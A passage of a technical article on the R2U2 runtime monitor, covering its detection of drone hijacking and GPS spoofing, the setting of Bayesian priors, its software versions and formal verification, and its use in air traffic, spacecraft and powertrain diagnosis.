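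In the hijacking case, an attacker tried to connect to the aircraft with a second ground station, requested information about it, and then flooded it with commands to fly somewhere else. The attacker also changed the aircraft's home position. The real operator's corrections had no lasting effect because the attacker's new commands immediately replaced them.

The longer 2017 article by Rozier and Schumann, again with Moosbrugger, follows two health nodes through this attack. One gives the probability of an attack, and the other gives the probability that the radio uplink is working properly. At five time steps a second, the results were:

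| Time | Change in the evidence | Attack | Healthy uplink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 110 s | many bad packets | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| 196 s | unusual commands, repeated often | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 212 s | unusual or dangerous commands in flight | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 256 s | bad packets leave the rule's time window | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 280 s | flood of navigation commands | 0.95 | little change |

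The bad packets alone suggested a poor radio link. Once the strange commands arrived, an attack became a better explanation for the packets, so the probability of a healthy uplink rose again. The probability of an attack reached 0.98 about 68 seconds before the flood of navigation commands began, which might have given the aircraft time to respond.

Then, 24 seconds before the flood, the probability dropped to 0.40 because the bad packets had fallen outside their rule's time window and the network has no memory. Engineers could reduce this problem by lengthening the window or adding a rule that keeps an alarm active after the probability passes a threshold.

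An attacker can spoof GPS by sending false signals that gradually shift an aircraft's calculated position. In a laboratory test with the real flight computer, the DragonEye appeared to be flying straight to its next waypoint while it was heading for a place the attacker had chosen. R2U2 had no access to the true position, so it monitored the difference between the GPS position and the motion measured by the inertial sensors, and it flagged spoofing when the north and east differences grew too large. Poor GPS reception in mountains or cities can produce similar differences, so the group wanted the Bayesian network to use other evidence too, such as an earlier loss of satellite signals.

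In some test flights, the group tried to provoke false warnings with harmless events that imitated the signs of an attack. It used the results to adjust the models by trial and error, and published one demonstration flight for each attack. It did not measure detection or false-alarm rates, and left benchmarks for both to future work.

### Where the probabilities come from

Engineers can base some of the probabilities on statistics from earlier flights or on component datasheets, which may give an average time to failure. But no datasheet gives the probability that an attacker will send many bad packets. For the DragonEye models, the group mainly used what it called "educated guesses" and found good values hard to obtain.

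How much a wrong guess at a prior matters depends on the evidence. In the altimeter example, raising the laser altimeter's prior probability of health from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the calculated probability that it is healthy from 0.03 to 0.12 (again by hand calculation). The diagnosis stays the same because two other sources contradict the laser altimeter. In the magnetometer example, the evidence fits two faults equally well, so the diagnosis depends on the priors.

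Small errors can also matter when a rule uses a fixed threshold. For example, the Swift's low-altitude rule sets a threshold of 0.8 for the laser altimeter's health. When all the sensors agree, the published tables give 0.82. With a prior of 0.65 instead of 0.70, they would give 0.79, and the rule would fail even though nothing was wrong.

Engineers also choose the nodes, arrows and rules by hand. The network can compare only the causes they included, so it may attribute an unexpected fault to whichever of those causes fits best. The formulas are also easy to get wrong. For example, the published rule for dangerous commands has the form □(C ∧ ...), where C means that a change of settings has just arrived. Read literally, the rule requires a new change at every time step, but the group clearly meant to match a single change followed by an oscillation.

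Rozier and Schumann call this manual work a major bottleneck. In 2015 they estimated that writing and correcting the models took 10 hours for dangerous commands, 6 for hijacking and 10 for GPS spoofing. Setting up and running the simulations took another 30, 15 and 45 hours, respectively. These hours are modest for a research demonstration, but a complete aircraft would need many more models, each with its own tests.

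Some of this work can be automated. Ole Mengshoel and colleagues had already generated Bayesian networks from the wiring diagrams of a NASA test facility for aircraft and spacecraft power systems. Schumann and colleagues consider automatic generation essential for large software systems and propose deriving the models from requirements and design documents.

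## Software versions, Iowa State's redesign and uses beyond the first aircraft

In 2017 R2U2 was still a set of research prototypes. Besides the FPGA design, Rozier and Schumann describe a version for Matlab, which engineers used to develop models and study recorded data. They also describe a parallel version that ran on a chip with 16 or 64 cores and read the flight software's variables directly from memory.

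Another version ran inside NASA's Autonomy Operating System (AOS), a software platform for unmanned aircraft whose programs exchange messages over a shared software bus. R2U2 read its data from the bus and published its health estimates there for other programs. This arrangement isolated R2U2 less strictly than the read-only cable planned for the Swift, but the designers judged that it met the requirements of AOS. The AOS version ran live during flights of NASA's S1000, a small aircraft with eight rotors, but Rozier and Schumann give no detection results from those flights.

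NASA had not released any of this software to the public, and the group had yet to check the code thoroughly against its 2014 proofs.

By then Rozier had moved to Iowa State University, with a five-year grant from the US National Science Foundation and a NASA grant for monitoring autonomous space systems. Much of the later work on the temporal observers came from Iowa State. Schumann stayed at Ames and continued to work on Bayesian diagnosis.

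### The takeoff rule in version 3.0

The Iowa State group released version 3.0 in April 2023. *R2U2 V3 Demonstration Artifact* (Johannsen, Jones and colleagues, 2023) contains the source code and examples that others can rerun and compare with archived results. Version 3.0 had one hardware implementation and two software implementations, written in C and C++. The C version reserves all its memory in advance, because many flight systems do not let a program request more while it is running.

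Engineers previously wrote rules in a language that was modelled on the hardware and allowed only one operation in each numerical expression. The new language accepts compound expressions, so the takeoff rule can require the altitude minus the runway's altitude to reach 600 feet.

A new compiler, C2PO, checks the rule for type errors and, according to the R2U2 documentation, simplifies its tree before producing the monitor's instructions. The monitor's Booleanizer can do the arithmetic and the comparison with 600 feet. The temporal logic engine evaluates the rest with four operators: "eventually", "not", "and", and "not" again.

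If another rule also contains "reach 600 feet within 40 seconds", the compiler keeps one copy of that branch and uses its verdicts for both rules. Kempa and colleagues had found that this sharing made monitoring randomly generated formulas 37% faster but saved only 4.3% of the memory. Rules for a real aircraft may save more, since many repeat conditions such as "the aircraft is flying".

A web interface shows the engineer the tree and estimates the time and memory the rule needs. For the takeoff rule, the queue for the takeoff command has about 800 places and uses most of the memory. The time estimate for software assumes a fixed number of processor cycles for each operation, so it is only a guide.

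The engineer can also mark the rule as a contract, with the takeoff command as its assumption and the climb as its guarantee. R2U2 then reports "inactive" when there is no takeoff command. Without this option it reports "true", so a long run of true verdicts may only mean that no takeoff command was given.

These tools make a rule easier to write, but an engineer can still write the wrong one. *R2U2 Playground* (Aurandt, 2025) presents a web page for finding such mistakes, where users can run a formula one step at a time and watch the verdicts appear on a timeline.

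The public R2U2 repository offers the code under the Apache 2.0 and MIT open-source licences. It has build instructions for a C version and a newer Rust version, but none for the FPGA hardware.

The current software also appears to have no Bayesian unit. The *Execution Engines* page of R2U2's C documentation lists only two engines that process data, the Booleanizer and the temporal logic engine, and the Rust documentation lists the same two. It is unclear whether version 3.0 still had a Bayesian unit. Anyone who downloads R2U2 now gets verdicts on rules and needs other software to work out which component has failed.

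### Checking the monitor itself

In 2025 Aurandt, Jones and Rozier, in *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, addressed the gap between the proofs and the code. The safe part of Rust prevents a program from reading or writing past the end of an array, which a faulty C program can do. They translated the C monitor by hand into a form of Rust that can run on a microcontroller without an operating system.

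They also wrote proofs for the queues and for every operator that the monitor implements directly, and in doing so found several errors in the existing software. One was in the queues. If the positions for reading and writing coincided, a read always came back empty, so a queue with one place could never deliver a verdict. Later releases fixed some of the errors, and version 3.0 masked what remained by giving every queue two extra places. The correct size is:

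queue size = max(longest delay on the other input − shortest delay on this input, 0) + 1

For the takeoff command this gives 801 places instead of 803, which hardly matters. But many queues need only one place, and version 3.0 gave them three.

The faulty queue algorithms came from the 2020 work on Robonaut2, a NASA robot, so these corrections do not affect the proofs from 2014.

The old algorithm for the "until" operator gave correct verdicts, but sometimes late. The R2U2 documentation gives the example (□[0, 3] p) U[2, 4] q. If q is true at step 2, the formula holds at step 0 whatever the value of p. The old algorithm still waited for the verdict on □[0, 3] p at step 2, which might not arrive until step 5. The new algorithm reports true at step 2, in line with the R2U2 designers' promise of a verdict as soon as the data allowed one.

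The Rust version also runs more operators directly. "Or" now takes one instruction instead of four, and the takeoff rule takes three operators instead of four. Each temporal instruction shrank from 28 bytes to 16.

The meaning of "since" has changed, so engineers should check old rules about the past before reusing them. For example, a rule might require the radio link to have been healthy since a reset 5 to 10 seconds ago. Earlier versions required a healthy link up to the present, but the new version checks only up to 5 seconds ago. A link that failed 2 seconds ago would therefore violate the rule in earlier versions but satisfy it in the new one.

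Aurandt and colleagues used Verus to check the Rust code against the proofs. A programmer states what must be true before and after each function runs, and Verus uses an automatic solver to check that the code always meets these conditions. The team wrote 487 lines of conditions, covering 25 operators.

Verus also found places where integer arithmetic could overflow. With 16-bit numbers, for example, adding 1 to 32,767 can give −32,768, and an altitude check would then treat a very high aircraft as if it were below the ground. The new code limits the result to the largest or smallest possible value and sets a warning flag.

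The verification has large gaps. Verus could not handle floating-point numbers, some kinds of memory reference, or the modulo operation, which the queues use to wrap around from the last position to the first. The verification also excludes the compiler, so a correct monitor could still run a wrongly translated rule. Aurandt and colleagues partly made up for this by exhaustively testing all the future-time operators with an existing method.

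They compared the speed and memory use of the Rust version and version 3.0 on four sets of rules, over a million time steps on a desktop computer. The Rust version was 1.5 to 10.5 times faster, measured by the time within which the monitor finished 95% of the steps. It used 1.5 to 3 times less queue memory and 2 to 2.7 times less instruction memory. They attribute most of the speedup to the smaller number of instructions, so a C version with the same changes might do about as well.

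They also ran the Rust version on a microcontroller with a 48 MHz clock and 48 kilobytes of working memory:

| Set of rules | Number of rules | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Power system of the CySat-I satellite | 22 | 5.4 ms |
| Aerobraking control of the Nova Somnium sounding rocket | 16 | 2.5 ms |
| Hand-written rules about the future | 35 | 5.6 ms |
| Hand-written rules about the past | 35 | 8.0 ms |

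At the Swift's 20 steps a second, the monitor has 50 milliseconds per step, so all four sets fit easily. Their running times are averages, though, and a guarantee for a flight computer would have to be based on the longest possible time.

### A machine-checked definition of the logic

Aurandt and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand, and such proofs can contain mistakes. Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. Kosaian, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it in *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* to define MLTL, the logic R2U2 uses, and to prove basic facts about it. For example, they proved that "always p" means the same as "not eventually not p", an equivalence that R2U2's compilers have used to rewrite formulas.

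They also verified formula progression, a method that updates a formula after each step of data. For example, if the Swift has 800 steps left to reach 600 feet and is still too low, the updated formula requires it to reach 600 feet within 799 steps. Isabelle can turn the verified method into a working program. During the verification, they fixed several errors in the published proofs for formula progression and found another in a published proof about the "release" operator.

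None of these corrections concerns R2U2's 2014 observers. The formalisation establishes what a formula means but does not show whether R2U2 evaluates it correctly. Aurandt and colleagues hope to formalise R2U2 in a similar way, and suggest using the verified program to supply correct answers for automatic tests.

Such tests would need care at the end of a recording. If the data stop 10 seconds after takeoff with the aircraft still below 600 feet, the formal definition makes "eventually 600 feet" false, but R2U2 assumes that more data will come and gives no verdict yet.

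### Rules for air traffic

The Iowa State group also tried R2U2 on a traffic management system for unmanned aircraft. Operators' ground stations send flight plans to a central server, which approves or rejects them and then follows each aircraft's position to predict conflicts. Hammer, Cauwels and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating runtime verification into an automated UAS traffic management system*, extended a 2020 study and wrote 124 rules for the aircraft, the ground stations and the server. For example:

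- Every aircraft must stay between latitudes 41.6000° and 41.6720°.
- Air pressure must not change by more than 0.4 hectopascals between two readings, since a larger change would mean an impossible climb or descent.
- If an aircraft is moving on a heading between 90° and 180°, its latitude should fall and its longitude should rise.
- The waypoint an aircraft is flying towards must be in its approved flight plan.

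The test lasted 42 minutes and involved 20 simulated aircraft, one of them using real flight hardware. Hammer and colleagues ran R2U2 afterwards on the recorded data, because connecting it live would have required changes to the traffic system's core functions and network.

One aircraft had deliberately left its approved route, and R2U2 flagged the unapproved waypoint. R2U2 also caught faults the group added to the recordings, such as a 100-hectopascal drop in one aircraft's pressure reading. Hammer and colleagues graphed results for six of the rules and did not report detection or false-alarm rates for the full set.

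Missing radio messages made some verdicts flicker between true and false. The group added a time window to the latitude rule, giving □[0, 3] (latitude in range), which it says avoids false alarms. The window keeps an alarm steady during a long fault, but a single bad reading makes the formula false at four steps, so an isolated false alarm would last longer than before. The printed pressure rule has the form ¬□[0, 3] ¬(pressure change in range), which fails only after four bad readings in a row and so removes isolated errors. The two formulas look alike, so an engineer could easily choose the wrong one.

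The study also introduced a shorthand for applying one rule to a whole set of aircraft or waypoints. With 20 aircraft, the server needed 42 rules instead of 802. In the group's tests, the shorthand cut memory use by about 42% and running time by 40% on average. However, R2U2 then reports only that some aircraft has broken the rule, not which one, so the operator would have to look for it. Version 3.0 later added support for such sets to its language.

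### Robots and spacecraft

Aurandt and colleagues list the traffic study among R2U2's deployments, so the monitor did not necessarily run live in every deployment they list.

Kempa and colleagues put R2U2 on the FPGA that controls the knee of Robonaut2, a humanoid robot, to distinguish between faults in real time. Kosaian and colleagues write that NASA embedded these rules in the knee of the Robonaut2 on the International Space Station, but they report no diagnoses from orbit.

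CySat-I is a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard units. R2U2 checks 22 rules for its electrical power system, and the design uses the verdicts to start recovery from a fault without human help. Aurandt and colleagues found that these rules run quickly on a small processor, but they did not make their measurements on the satellite, so the results are not evidence that R2U2 has recovered it from a fault in space.

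In the abstract of a 2024 keynote, Rozier also listed a sounding rocket and NASA's Lunar Gateway, a planned space station in orbit around the Moon, among the systems that carry R2U2. Kosaian and colleagues reported that the team developing the Gateway's vehicle system manager, the software that oversees the station, chose MLTL after an extensive survey of verification tools and was running R2U2. The station had not been launched, so the team was using R2U2 in development, not in flight.

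### Building the network from a failure analysis

Schumann later returned to diagnosis, and to the complaint that engineers had to build every Bayesian network by hand. *Beyond Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, by Kulkarni and Schumann (2025), proposed deriving the network from documents that aerospace engineers already write. The main one is a failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail and the causes and effects of each failure. These entries become the nodes, and arrows run from causes to failures and from failures to effects.

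They tested the idea on a simulated electric powertrain for an unmanned aircraft, with a battery, a motor and an electronic speed controller. R2U2 processed simulated signals and did not run on an aircraft.

In one test, the battery voltage signal dropped out for up to 30 seconds at a time, which could look like an empty battery. A rule that required a low voltage for the full 30 seconds removed these false readings. With a reading every 10 seconds, ignoring a low voltage that lasts 15 minutes requires storing 90 values. Kulkarni and Schumann calculate that a dynamic Bayesian network would need 90 copies of the basic network to do the same, though they did not build one to compare.

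The other test involved two motor faults, a worn bearing and a damaged winding. Both can raise the current and overheat the motor, and once the motor was hot, the network gave both a high probability. R2U2 distinguished them by applying two rules to the network's output over time. One diagnosed a worn bearing if its probability alone had been high for some time before both were high, and the other did the same for the winding. In the two simulated failures, these rules identified the right cause after a delay.

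Kulkarni and Schumann also recommend feeding R2U2's "maybe" verdicts into the network. In their example, the aircraft must reach 300 feet within 20 seconds, and they expect the synchronous observer to report false if it has not done so by then. The 2014 version of that observer would instead keep reporting "maybe", as it would with the takeoff rule.

The method only partly addresses the objection to hand-built models. Engineers no longer have to draw the network from scratch, and they can trace each node to an entry in the failure analysis. But people write that analysis too, so any fault they overlook will be missing from the network. The probabilities still come partly from expert judgement.

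Engineers still write the temporal rules by hand, which risks mistakes. For the bearing rule, the explanation says the network must indicate a possible bearing fault for at least 100 seconds, but the printed formula gives 20. Kulkarni and Schumann plan to replace this step with FRET, an open-source tool that translates structured English into temporal logic. They do not report how many hours their method saved or whether the generated network diagnoses faults as well as one built by hand.
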